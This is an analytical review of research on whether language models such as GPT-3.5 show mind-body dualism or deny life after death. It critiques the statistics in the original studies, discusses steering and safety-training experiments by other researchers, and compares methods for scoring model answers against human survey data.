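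Berent and Sansiveri also conclude that the dualist tendency grew from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. The trait effect grew in three of the five wordings but shrank in the other two, from 0.07 to 0.02 in Version 2 and from 0.04 to zero in Version 5. The two models also differed in more than their ability to learn from text, since OpenAI had trained only GPT-3.5 to follow instructions. GPT-3 could not reliably answer a question about one plus one, so its weak trait effect is an unreliable baseline.

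### "No" to every trait after death

The researchers gave the afterlife probe only to GPT-3.5, not to the base model. The five wordings followed the same plan as before. For the trait of telling right from wrong, the question in Version 1 was "Will he still be able to have this thought after he dies?" and in Version 5 it was "Will this still be the case after he dies?" GPT-3.5 answered "no" for every trait in all five versions, with an average score of 0.00.

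People in the group's earlier studies had read an instruction to assume an afterlife, so the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the same instruction in a sixth prompt. It told the model to suppose that people continue to exist in some capacity after they die, asked which psychological traits would be most likely to persist, and ended with the question from Version 1. The score was still 0.00. It is hard to accept that premise and still deny John all 80 traits, so GPT-3.5 seems to have answered as though the premise were not there.

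For comparison, twenty people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, answered the Version 5 question while assuming an afterlife. They scored epistemic traits 0.13 higher than the other traits. Another twenty answered without that assumption. They rarely said "yes", but still scored epistemic traits 0.032 higher.

GPT-3.5's answers resembled those of people who had not been told to assume an afterlife, which were also close to zero. In the 24-country study of Bill and his grandmother, the most common response was "no" to all six traits. The main difference is that people's answers changed a great deal when they were told to assume an afterlife, while GPT-3.5's did not change at all. Berent and Sansiveri connect this with earlier findings that GPT-3.5 tends to treat open questions as if they had one correct answer. That tendency does not explain why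 it settled on "no".

GPT-3.5 answered "no" to every question in the afterlife probe, so the probe can't show whether it ranked some traits above others. This is a *floor effect*, in which answers that are all at the bottom of the scale hide any difference between the items.

Rounding may have hidden small differences. For Version 5 of the brain-scan probe, the article reports averages of 0.00 for both classes and says that GPT-3.5's scores had no variance. But it also reports a p-value of .061 and an effect size of −0.42 for the comparison, which can't be calculated without some variance, so the scores must have differed beyond the second decimal place. The same could also be true of the afterlife probe. For example, average scores of 0.004 for thoughts and 0.001 for other traits would both be reported as 0.00, although the odds of "yes" would be four times as high for thoughts.

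### Did GPT-3.5 have two conflicting biases?

In their 2023 preprint, Berent and Sansiveri called GPT-3.5's dualist bias "full-blown". In the 2024 journal version, they called the evidence mixed and added the explanation that GPT-3.5 had acquired two biases from text. They saw one, a tendency to treat thoughts as less bodily than other traits, in its brain-scan answers. They thought the other, a tendency to treat life as ending at death, determined its answers to the afterlife probe.

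The researchers argue that GPT-3.5 was not simply a physicalist, because a consistent physicalist should expect thoughts to show up in the brain as readily as anger does, and GPT-3.5 did not answer that way. They add that people have the same conflict. Participants in their study who were not asked to assume an afterlife mostly said "no", yet still favoured epistemic traits. The researchers also cite Bering's extinctivists as an example.

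The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Bering's extinctivists, like the people in this study, showed the conflict in their answers about the dead, where they treated some traits as more likely to survive than others. GPT-3.5 never did this, and its supposed dualism appears only when the question is about a living man in a scanner.

The afterlife probe was also easy to pass. The researchers reasoned that if GPT-3.5 leaned towards dualism, its lower scores for thoughts should either disappear or reverse when the question was about death. The difference reverses in people, as in Berent's experiment with the copied body, but in GPT-3.5 it only disappeared. It would also disappear in any model that answers "no" to everything, so GPT-3.5's zeros could come from a hidden dualist leaning, consistent physicalism, or a tendency to produce "no" after the words "after he dies".

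GPT-3.5 also did not always answer differently about scans and about death. With the brief wording of Version 5, it scored 0.00 for both classes of trait in both probes, and Version 2 gave almost the same result. The difference between the probes, which the researchers treat as the sign of dualism, therefore depends on the wording too.

The remaining answers, about brain scans, may reflect what the models learned from people's writing about brain scans rather than any view of minds and bodies. Robinson (2004), in *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, says that fMRI shows which regions "light up" when someone moves or tells a lie, and that it can reveal what underlies emotions. Another article, *Empirical neuroenchantment*, warns that even the most advanced tools cannot yet read minds or unlock complex thoughts. A model trained on many sentences like these could well answer "yes" about an action and "no"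 about "a thought".

Two articles can't establish what most of the training text contained. Robinson's examples also include thinking of a loved one, which would favour a "yes" for at least some thoughts. But this explanation easily accounts for the effect of the bare label, because writers who doubt that scans can read thoughts use the word "thought" and rarely discuss whether a scan can detect someone distinguishing right from wrong.

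In the pilot work, the researchers asked both models about nine abilities that scans are known to detect, including moving one's hands and recognising melodies. Each model was less accurate about the cognitive abilities than about sensations and actions, especially when the prompt included the label. Berent and Sansiveri take this as a further sign of dualism, but the result would be just as likely if the models had read more about scans of movement and sight than about scans of thinking. In describing their materials, they also list recognising colours as both a sensory and a cognitive ability. This may be a slip, but if it isn't, the same ability appeared under two different labels.

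There is better evidence for people than for GPT-3.5 that the brain-scan question measures more than beliefs about brain scanners. People give similar answers when asked about an exact copy of the body, or about which traits show up in particular organs such as the face or the gut. Nobody asked GPT-3.5 those questions. If it had expected a copy of John's body to have his anger but not his knowledge of right and wrong, beliefs about the limits of brain scanners could not explain the answer.

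Even among people, the direction of the effect may depend on the question. In *Love is in the soul, math is in the brain*, Cruz and Mata (2026) asked people how strongly they associate different psychological phenomena with the brain and with the soul or spirit. The more a phenomenon involves first-person experience, the more people assigned it to the soul and the less to the brain. As the title suggests, people associated love less with the brain than mathematics, whereas Berent's participants expected thoughts to be harder to find in the brain than emotions. A model that reproduced one of these patterns could therefore contradict the other.

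### Problems with the statistics

The researchers ran their tests across traits, comparing one set of forty scores with another. This makes sense when each trait gets its own prompt. But Versions 2 and 3 leave out the sentence about John's trait. If the full set of prompts follows the printed wording, all forty prompts about thoughts in each of these versions are identical, and the researchers counted one repeated question as forty separate items.

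Forty answers to one question hardly vary, and this inflates some of the statistics. Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. In Version 2, GPT-3's trait effect of 0.07 gives a *d* of 5.2, while people's larger effect of 0.25 gives only 1.3. In Version 3, GPT-3's average of 0.49 for thoughts comes out as overwhelmingly below 0.5 (t = −27.92), even though the article says that GPT-3 never scored thoughts below chance. A difference of 0.01 in answers to what may be a single repeated prompt is not evidence about how GPT-3 judges thoughts.

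The results for GPT-3 also contain errors. The column headed "SE", for standard error, holds standard deviations, which are several times larger. The effect sizes for comparisons with chance measure the distance from zero instead of from 0.5. As a result, the same human average of 0.58 has an effect size of 3.87 in the table for GPT-3 and 0.56 in the table for GPT-3.5.

The human afterlife data also have problems. For the group that did not assume an afterlife, the article reports t(19) = 2.43 and p = .017. The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size, and 19 would mean a test across the twenty people. But a t of 2.43 with 19 degrees of freedom gives a p of about .025. The printed p fits 78 degrees of freedom, as in a test across the 80 traits. Both p values are below the usual threshold of .05, but a test across traits does not show that other people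 would answer similarly.

This matters because the effect is small. If each of the twenty participants judged all 80 traits, a difference of 0.032 amounts to about 26 more "yes" answers for the forty epistemic traits than for the other forty, out of 800 answers for each group. A single participant who said "yes" to all the epistemic traits and to 14 of the others could account for the whole difference, and a test across traits would still have found it significant. Larger studies can't settle whether people favour thoughts over emotions and actions, because they mostly compare mental traits with bodily needs.

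For the group that did assume an afterlife, the trait effect was 0.13, with t(78) = 4.94 and a reported *d* of 0.781. The degrees of freedom are those of a comparison between two separate groups of forty traits, which would give a *d* of about 1.10. The reported *d* matches the formula for forty matched pairs instead.

The preprint and the journal version also give conflicting sources for one set of human answers to the brain-scan probe, which averaged 0.50 for epistemic traits and 0.66 for non-epistemic traits. The preprint attributes them to a new group of 30 people who repeated an earlier experiment, while the journal version attributes them to the earlier, published research.

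These errors don't change the reported averages, and GPT-3.5's scores of 0.05 and 0.88 in Version 1 are far apart by any test. But the errors do undermine any attempt to rank the effects by size or to treat the small ones as established. Berent and Sansiveri released the prompts, responses and code, so other researchers can redo the tests even though OpenAI has retired the models.

### Has anyone repeated the study?

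No one appears to have asked later models the same questions, or to have tested them trait by trait on what survives death. Several 2026 studies each come close in some respect.

*Machine Theory of Mind*, a preprint, is the nearest in design. It covers 65 mental capacities, including remembering things, feeling physical pain and understanding right and wrong. The researchers combined each capacity with 16 entities, such as a newborn, a robot, God, a zombie and a patient in a coma, and collected 178 ratings of every combination on a scale from 0 to 7. The entities did not include a dead person. The ratings also show that single answers can be unstable. They ranged from 0 to 7 in 31 per cent of the combinations, and all 178 were the same in only 15 per cent.

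Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a survey of 42 questions about human nature, knowledge and reality. One question is whether reality has a spiritual dimension or consists only of matter and energy, but none is about what happens to a person after death.

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, gave three small models from the Llama and Gemma families the standard survey question of whether there is life after death. On a scale from −1 for "no" to +1 for "yes", the models averaged −0.73 and people +0.61. The models leaned towards "no", as GPT-3.5 did. But the question measures explicit belief in an afterlife, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would still rate love as more likely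 than hunger to survive death.

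## Why do chat models tend to deny life after death?

GPT-3.5 denied that John could do anything after he died, and the three small models that Kim and colleagues tested also leaned towards "no". In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) found that six larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave religious beliefs low confidence ratings when answering as themselves. Guan's results concern explicit beliefs, so their explanation may not apply to GPT-3.5's judgements about what persists after death.

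### Three possible causes

Chat models may deny life after death because they learned from scientific writing. Textbooks and articles about the brain describe thinking as dependent on a living body, and a model trained on them could learn that "no" usually follows a factual-sounding question about the dead. If so, a base model should already tend to answer "no", and post-training should make little difference.

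But the training text also contains sermons, obituaries and ghost stories. Tunguz, an investor who blogs about AI, notes that 46 per cent of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, is in English, and he says a base model imitates the voice of a college-educated American. Most Americans tell Pew that there is life after death, so a model that reproduced their beliefs would tend to output "yes". Science writing could explain the denial only if the wording of the question made scientific text a better guide to the next word than religious text.

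Another possible cause, the one Berent and Sansiveri mention, is a tendency to treat open questions as if they had one correct answer. A model with this tendency should give nearly the same answer each time it is asked a given question, whether about death, politics or morality. One of the other causes would still have to explain why the answer about death is "no".

Post-training could also cause the denial. Developers train assistants not to claim that they are conscious, partly because such claims can feed users' delusions. If a model represents the minds of machines, animals and spirits in related ways, training it to deny that machines have minds might make it deny the other kinds too. In that case, a base model should give more "yes" answers about life after death than the assistant made from it, and undoing some of the training should make those answers more common again.

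Post-training could also make models less likely to deny life after death. Guan points out that developers often tune assistants to treat religious beliefs with respect and to avoid taking a position on matters of faith, which would lead to neutral answers rather than denial. The low confidence ratings show that the six models do not generally avoid expressing doubt about religion.

### The "correct answer" effect

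Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, tested the same GPT-3.5 model as Berent and Sansiveri. They gave it 14 psychology studies that a large replication project had run on people, and ran each about 1,000 times. They sampled at temperature 1, so a model that gave two answers similar probabilities would have produced both.

In six of the 14 studies, the answers varied so little that the researchers could not run the planned analysis. One of these studies asked whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and another asked whether the respondent would rather kiss a favourite film star or receive $50. People disagree about such things, but GPT-3.5 answered as if each question had one correct answer. If 1,000 independent runs all give the same answer, the probability of any other answer is very likely below 0.3 per cent. GPT-3.5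 always answered "no" to the questions about John, but its answers were also nearly uniform on topics unrelated to death.

Some of these uniform answers had little to do with the content of the question. When asked about its politics, GPT-3.5 identified as conservative in 99.6 per cent of runs, but as liberal in 99.3 per cent when Park and colleagues reversed the order of the answer choices. Its answers to the moral questions that followed leaned right in both cases. Most of the other uniform answers stayed the same when the order changed.

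The order of the options is unlikely to explain why GPT-3.5 answered "no" about John after his death. The brain-scan prompts also ended with an instruction to answer yes or no, and GPT-3.5 often answered "yes" to those.

Newer models are also consistent. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave each of eight models their 42-question survey ten times, shuffling the options each time. On average, two runs of the same model differed on 13 per cent of the questions, compared with 22 per cent for runs of two different models. Two runs of Claude Opus 5 differed on only 5 per cent. The models were unanimous on 53 of the survey's 119 positions. A firm denial of life after death from a current model would fit this pattern.

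### What happens when researchers alter the model

Kim and colleagues tested whether post-training causes chat models to deny life after death by changing how finished assistants work. They used three models that were already old in 2026: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The question "Do you believe there is life after death?" came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, and the only options were "yes" and "no". The researchers measured the probability that each model assigned to each option instead of collecting written answers.

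The researchers tested each model in its ordinary form, with the effect of its safety training weakened, and while steering it towards claiming to be conscious. *Steering* means changing the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. The researchers recorded these numbers for many replies that affirm consciousness ("there is something it is like for me") and many that deny it, took the average difference between the two sets, and added a multiple of this difference while the model was answering the survey.

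Because there are only two options, the share of "yes" answers is (s + 1) / 2, where s is the published score on a scale from −1 to +1.

| | Score | Share of "yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | −0.73 | 13.5 |
| Safety training weakened | −0.07 | 46.5 |
| Steered towards claims of consciousness | +0.53 | 76.5 |
| People | +0.61 | 80.5 |

The last column shows the share of people who said "yes" and, for models, the probability of "yes" averaged over the three of them. An average of 13.5 per cent could mean that all three models were close to that figure, or that two were near zero and the third was at about 40 per cent. The researchers break down twelve other results by model, but not this one.

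Winnie Street, who co-wrote the study, attributes the result to connections in how the models represent different kinds of mind (interview in Live Science, *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models*). Because of these connections, she says, training that suppresses claims about the model's own mind also suppresses claims about minds in animals, rivers and supernatural beings. Similarly, people who tend to see minds in non-human things also tend to hold spiritual beliefs.

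The prompt's wording may be a simpler explanation for part of the change. The prompt told the model it could decline by choosing "the neutral option", but the question about life after death had no neutral option. A cautious assistant might treat "no" as the closest thing to declining. Weakening its safety training could then make "yes" more likely by making the model less cautious, without changing what it had learned about spirits or minds.

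The answers about God fit the explanation that the models were avoiding commitment. The survey's question about God offers several positions between belief and disbelief, including that there is no way to find out, while the question about life after death has only two answers. The ordinary models averaged +0.03 on the question about God, almost exactly neutral, while people averaged +0.58. If the models had simply learned to reject religion, they should have rejected God as firmly as life after death.

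### Belief, or a tendency to agree?

The same models also rated whether 13 supernatural or disputed things exist, including the ability to communicate with the dead. On the four-point scale, 0 means "definitely does not exist", 1 "probably does not", 2 "probably does" and 3 "definitely does". The table shows the average ratings for five of them.

| Item | Ordinary | Safety training weakened | Steered |
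|---|---|---|---|
| Vampires | 0.84 | 1.53 | 2.12 |
| Ghosts | 1.23 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
| Loch Ness monster | 1.25 | 1.35 | 2.05 |
| Communicating with the dead | 1.27 | 1.67 | 2.07 |
| Hypnotism | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.11 |

The ordinary models rated communication with the dead as probably impossible, and the steered models rated it as probably possible. This difference doesn't by itself show a return of spiritual belief, because the steered models gave almost the same rating to everything. Their ratings for all 13 items were between 2.05 and 2.16, and they rated vampires about as likely to exist as hypnotism. The ordinary models' highest and lowest ratings were almost a full point apart.

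Steering also made the models attribute minds to technology almost as much as to humans. On a scale from 0 to 10, the ordinary models gave technology, such as cars and television sets, an average of 1.88 for having things like intentions and emotions, and people gave it 1.86. After steering, the models' average rose to 6.82, compared with 7.11 for humans. Kim and colleagues describe the steered models' survey answers as more human-like, which is true on the General Social Survey, but the ordinary models were much closer to people in how they rated the minds of machines.

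Steering may therefore have made the models agree with almost anything. Most Americans say "yes" to life after death, so a model that agrees with everything will answer that question more like Americans do. Guan ran a check that supports this interpretation. He used the same public collection of replies to steer two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and asked them about plainly false attributes as well as mental ones. On a scale from 0 to 9, steering Qwen towards rather than away from claims of consciousness raised its ratings of attributes such as having feelings by 3.5 points and of attributes such as holding a passport by 3.4 points.

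The likely reason is that nearly all the replies in the collection are about mental attributes. "Yes, I am conscious" and "no, I am not" differ both in what they claim about consciousness and in whether they say "yes", and nothing in the collection separates the two differences. In a further run, steering made Llama-3.1-8B more confident in both natural and spiritual explanations of events in an invented village, and a third of its replies never reached a final answer. Guan concludes that we can learn nothing from these runs about where the models' views on spiritual matters come from.

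The check doesn't prove that the same thing happened in the original study, which used different models and a separately chosen steering strength for each. Kim and colleagues also report that steered models expressed more hope and optimism. Some of the survey's statements are negative, such as "I hardly ever expect things to go my way", and a model that agreed with everything would accept those too. The study's tables give these results by subject area, so they don't show how the models answered the negative statements.

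General agreement explains the effect of weakening the safety training less well. Ghosts, the Loch Ness monster and communicating with the dead had nearly equal ratings in the ordinary models. Weakening the training raised the rating for communicating with the dead by 0.40 and for ghosts by 0.35, but for the Loch Ness monster by only 0.10. Steering raised all three by about 0.8. The Loch Ness monster would be an animal, not a spirit, so its smaller increase is consistent with safety training having specifically suppressed claims about spirits. However, the Loch Ness monster is only one item, and the rating for vampires rose by 0.70.

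The change from 13.5 to 46.5 per cent is therefore better evidence for the effect of safety training than the more striking change to 76.5. But 46.5 per cent is close to what random choice would produce, so the weakened models may have lost a firm preference for "no" more than they gained a belief in life after death. Their score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning didn't change, so they had not become worse at answering in general.

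### Differences between the three models

Kim and colleagues mostly report averages, which hide large differences between models. One prompt asked models to rate from 0 to 10 whether they had a soul, defined as a non-physical, immortal or transcendent essence. Llama-3-8B averaged 5.86 in its ordinary form, Gemma-2-2B averaged 1.36, and Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.00. All three had been through safety training, so this training doesn't always produce denial, at least on a question close to life after death.

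Belief in God hardly fits the general account either. Gemma-2-2B scored 5.00 in all three forms, on what the researchers describe as a 1-to-6 scale. Llama-3-8B rose from 4.13 to 4.66 when they weakened its safety training, but only to 4.41 when they steered it. On average, then, steering has the same effects as weakening safety training, only about twice as strong, but this does not hold for every model.

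The model-by-model results also raise doubts about the proposed mechanism. If models deny spirits because they have learned to deny their own consciousness, the two denials should weaken together.

| Change after weakening safety training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of own consciousness (0–10) | +0.95 | +5.68 | +0.15 |
| Average rating of supernatural items (0–3) | +0.22 | +0.72 | +0.34 |

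Gemma-2-9B kept denying that it was conscious, yet its supernatural ratings rose more than Llama's. Three models are too few to settle the question, and the researchers say that nobody has yet tested whether denying consciousness causes the other changes.

Larger models may differ. Nell Watson, an AI researcher at Singularity University, told Live Science that developers may tune their most advanced models quite differently from small open ones, though she thinks the underlying principle applies widely. Geoff Keeling, who co-wrote the study, said it was not very surprising that a model gives human-like answers once researchers have steered it so hard toward a human point of view.

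### Before and after post-training

The most direct test would be to ask a base model and the assistant made from it whether there is life after death. None of these researchers did this. Kim and colleagues used the base version of Llama-3-8B only to compare internal patterns of activity.

In that comparison, the pattern for saying that machines, animals or natural objects have minds pointed further away from the pattern for refusing harmful requests after post-training than before it. The angle between the two grew from 100 to 110 degrees, where 90 would mean that they were unrelated. Statements about physical properties, such as a robot's durability, showed no clear change. Post-training therefore seems to have affected how the model represents minds, but the comparison included no statements about the dead.

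Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a survey to a base model, Llama 3.1 70B, and its assistant version, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The survey measures whether people see the world as good, safe, enticing and alive. The base model's scores for Good, Safe and Alive were similar to people's, while its score for Enticing was slightly lower than is usual for people. The assistant scored lower than the base model on the first three scales and about the same on Enticing.

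None of the scales measures belief in an afterlife. The closest is Alive, which includes the statements "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose" and "The universe needs me for something important". Someone can accept or reject both statements whether or not they expect to survive death.

The base model's human-like scores also need some caution because they may partly reflect random answers. Its answers varied more from run to run than the assistant's, and a model that chose answers at random would average 2.5 on the scale from 0 to 5. People average 2.88 on Safe and 3.01 on Alive, and they vary enough that 2.5 is well within the normal range, so random answers could look human on those two scales. On Good, random answers would fall just below the usual human range, so randomness probably doesn't explain the whole result.

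The researchers suggest that training a model to anticipate harm in many kinds of requests might also lead it to describe the world as less safe and less good. This is a plausible explanation for the Safe score but does little to explain why the Alive score fell. Meta's post-training combined several methods, and the researchers can't tell which ones mattered from only one pair of models. They propose giving the survey to models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. With an added question about life after death, the same experiment could test whether a particular stage leads models to deny it.

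Post-training can change answers to questions that it never covered. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that, in experiments on ten models, training on reactions that reflected a particular belief made the models more likely to choose that belief on items outside the training. None of the 576 replies in the test appeared word for word in the training text. The particular belief had about twice the effect of its positive or negative tone, so the models did not merely become more positive or negative in general. Developers could therefore have made assistants more sceptical about the dead without using any examples about death, though these experiments do not show whether they did.

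Results from another survey also suggest that training text is not the whole explanation. Tunguz reports that The Economist gave AI models questions from the World Values Survey, which compares values across countries. Two models from the same company, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored at opposite ends of the scale from secular to traditional values. Tunguz attributes such differences to post-training. The two models may also have learned from different text, so the contrast is only suggestive.

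The sceptical default also depends on the conversation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues let two copies of the same model exchange 60 messages on any subject they liked. In four of the seven models they tried, the conversation turned to spiritual or meditative language within the first half and stayed there. Six of the models then took the surveys with the conversation still in context. They described the world as more alive than before and were more likely to say that nature is conscious. The opening instruction, which told the models they had complete freedom to explore, accounts for some of this. Still, post-training clearly left these assistants able to produce spiritual writing, and may only have made it unlikely in reply to a bare survey question.

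### How often models mention religion

In ordinary conversation, users rarely ask for a yes or no. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) put 150 open questions to 27 models in May 2026 and checked whether each answer mentioned religion, counting even a reference to prayer or a rabbi. The questions covered topics including forgiveness, marriage, addiction and grief, and one was "What happens after we die?" On average, about 8 per cent of the answers mentioned religion.

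The researchers also asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect the answer to each question to mention religion. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*, people expected answers about grief and loss to mention religion 59 per cent of the time, while the models' answers did so 16 per cent of the time. Across all subjects, the figures ranged from 45 to 59 per cent for people and from 5 to 16 per cent for models.

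According to figures in Axios, grief was among the subjects on which models mentioned religion most often, though still rarely. The results section of the article by Wingate and colleagues matches these figures, but its abstract and discussion list grief among the subjects on which models mention religion least.

The study probably overstates the general gap between models and people. The researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch. They also asked people what they would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people, which may differ from what they want from a chatbot. The scoring could also be strict. One GPT-5.4 answer was counted as having no religious content even though it ended by suggesting a talk with a therapist, counsellor or "spiritual advisor".

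A model can leave religion out of an answer without denying it. One of the questions was "How old is the universe?", and a model that replied "13.8 billion years" without mentioning creation stories scored zero. Recommending a therapist to a grieving widow also implies nothing about whether her husband still exists. But the low rate suggests that assistants give secular answers unless the user brings up religion, and a model that does this might also answer "no" to a survey question that permits no explanation.

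Wingate and colleagues suspect that the tendency is a side effect of training that favours therapeutic and practical advice. It probably doesn't come from an explicit rule, since they found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the documents in which the two companies describe how their models should behave.

They also say that models turn to religion more readily in questions about death or the meaning of life than in questions about everyday problems. A model asked openly what happens after we die may describe what several religions teach and what scientists think. If the same model can only answer "yes" or "no", it has to leave all of that out, so its "no" may look much more like a firm denial than its longer answer would.

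## How should questions be worded and scored so that models and people can be compared?

A model can look more certain about death in a yes-or-no answer than in a longer one. Researchers make several other choices that can create or hide a difference between models and people, starting with how they turn a model's output into a number.

### Four ways to read an answer

Berent and Sansiveri's score, the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", ignores everything else the model might have written. Suppose a researcher asks whether John can still tell right from wrong after he dies, and the model gives a probability of 0.05 to "No", 0.02 to "no", 0.02 to "Yes", 0.01 to "yes" and 0.90 to "As". Adding up the variants of each word, much as Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, do, gives

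score = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.07) = 0.30

In nine runs out of ten, though, this model would begin a sentence such as "As an AI model, I cannot answer that". *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) discards such openings before calculating the score. That is reasonable if researchers also report how much they discarded, since the 0.30 here is calculated from only a tenth of the model's probability.

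Companies also limit which probabilities they release. When *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) came out, ChatGPT returned at most the five most probable tokens and Gemini returned none. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the top 20 and estimates any missing answer from the probability left over. If the listed tokens add up to 0.999, a missing "yes" gets 0.001, which is the most it could be and might be far too high. Berent and Sansiveri retrieved ten responses, so they had no probability of "yes" for any trait where "yes" was not among the ten.

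For questions with a rating scale, researchers can calculate an *expected rating* by multiplying each rating by its probability and adding up the results. Take a scale from 1 ("the trait certainly ends") to 7 ("it certainly continues"), and a model that gives 0.6 to a rating of 1, 0.1 to 4 and 0.3 to 7:

expected rating = (1 × 0.6) + (4 × 0.1) + (7 × 0.3) = 3.1

A model that gave a probability of 0.9 to a rating of 3 and 0.1 to a rating of 4 would also score 3.1, although it would never choose either end of the scale. Researchers therefore need to look at the whole distribution as well as the average. The distribution can depend on the response format. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), ratings bunched around a few values when models had to choose from multiples of 10 from 0 to 100, and were spread more smoothly when models could give any number in that range.

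Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. This works without access to probabilities, but it is a poor way to study rare answers. If the probability of "yes" is 0.001, a researcher needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one "yes", and about 30,000 if the probability is 0.0001.

Repeated runs are especially useful for models that reason before answering, because the reasoning can differ each time and lead to a different answer. Researchers also have to check that the model did reason. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1 per cent of calls when set to a low level of reasoning.

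Finally, the model can answer in its own words, and a person or a second model can classify the answer. Huang did this with moral dilemmas and let the classifying model record "no clear commitment". Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers they both scored, and both found a clear decision in 97.5 per cent of all answers. Models might give a clear decision less often on questions about death.

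### When the methods disagree

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of getting answers from language models, using ten models and 32 million simulated answers to political surveys. It also varied how the answer options appeared, for instance by reversing their order or adding letters. With the largest models, answers read from the first token's probabilities agreed poorly across these formats, at 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.74 when the software forced the model to write one of the valid options, and to 0.76 when the model answered freely and then classified its own answer.

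The written answers also matched real voters better in the three surveys about voting. Reasoning did not consistently help. Ahnert and colleagues recommend against using token probabilities. However, their models were predicting how people described to them would answer, so the results may differ for a direct question about death.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways the first token can mislead. The model may begin a full sentence and give its answer later, or it may begin with a token that only looks like an answer, such as "A" used as the first word of a sentence instead of as an option label. "No" can mislead in the same way, because a model about to write "No one knows" would count as denying that John can still tell right from wrong.

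Even when the first token matches the written answer, its probability may not be comparable to a percentage of people. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested a small assistant, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 18 pairs of yes-or-no questions. For 17 of them, the model put nearly all the probability on one answer. Assistant training may partly explain this. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B-it, a recent assistant, puts nearly all its probability on one first token, while a base model spreads it more widely.

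This affects attempts to measure how close a model is to people. Kim and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions over the same answers and is zero when they are identical:

D = Σ p ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of people who give an answer and q is the model's probability for it. On life after death, 80.5 per cent of people said "yes". The ordinary models gave "yes" an average probability of 13.5 per cent, for a divergence of about 1.15. The models steered towards claims of consciousness averaged 76.5 per cent, for a divergence of about 0.005. By this measure the steered models match people almost perfectly, although they also rated vampires about as likely to exist as hypnotism. A low divergence on one question is no evidence that a model ranks traits as people do.

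To score whether a model answers that a trait continues after death, written answers are better than token probabilities. But if a model always writes "no", token probabilities are needed to find out whether "yes" is more probable for some traits than for others.

### What a score of zero can hide

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.001 for love and 0.0001 for hunger. To two decimal places both are 0.00, and the difference between them is only 0.0009. Yet "yes" is ten times as likely for love. *Log-odds* make this visible:

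log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives −6.9 for love and −9.2 for hunger, a difference of 2.3. The gap between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.91, which is easy to notice, is also 2.3 on this scale.

The size of a trait effect therefore depends on how willing the respondent is to say "yes" in general. If we add 5 to both log-odds, to represent a model that is more willing to say "yes" to every question, the probabilities become about 0.13 for love and 0.015 for hunger. The difference in probability grows from 0.0009 to 0.115, though the difference in log-odds stays the same. People in the study by Berent and Sansiveri showed a larger trait effect when they assumed an afterlife. The assumption may have strengthened their preference for thoughts, or it may only have made them more willing to say "yes" to every question.

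Log-odds need more care with people, because if none of twenty participants says "yes", the share is zero and its log-odds are undefined. The usual solution is *logistic regression*, a statistical model that estimates differences in log-odds from all the individual answers. In the study of Bill and his grandmother, the odds of "yes" were about five and a half times as high for mental traits as for bodily ones, a difference of 1.7 in log-odds. A model's answers to the same six questions could be compared with that figure even if it always wrote "no".

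Minor features of wording can easily change very small probabilities. The gap between 0.001 and 0.0001 could come from the length of the question or from how often two words occur together, so it would be evidence of a preference for love only if the same order appeared across many wordings. Researchers also sometimes limit extreme values before converting them. Guan, for example, treated ratings of a claim's likelihood below 2 per cent as 2 per cent. That is sensible for ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, but it would turn both 0.001 and 0.0001 into 0.02 and erase their order.

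Another remedy is to change the question so that answers don't cluster at the bottom of the scale. Guan told models about a village where one forecaster had been right about the river in 18 of 20 weeks and another in only 10. The models then judged what had caused various events, such as a summer fever. Most models rated a natural cause much higher when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the weaker one did. For spiritual causes, the choice of forecaster made almost no difference, but the models rated these claims only 0 to 7 out of 100 when nobody endorsed them, so the low ratings might have hidden an effect.

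Guan then told the models that they had lived in the village all their lives and that everyone there knew spirits existed. Their ratings for spiritual claims rose to between 26 and 63. In Qwen3.5-27B, the better forecaster's advantage on these claims grew from 1.9 to 18.4 points, slightly more than his advantage on natural claims. In Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the advantage stayed between 5 and 9 points, compared with 25 to 27 for natural claims. So the floor had hidden an effect in Qwen but explained little of the gap between spiritual and natural claims in the other three models. The new instructions also asked the models to play a villager, so they may have changed more than the floor.

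### Combining the two probes

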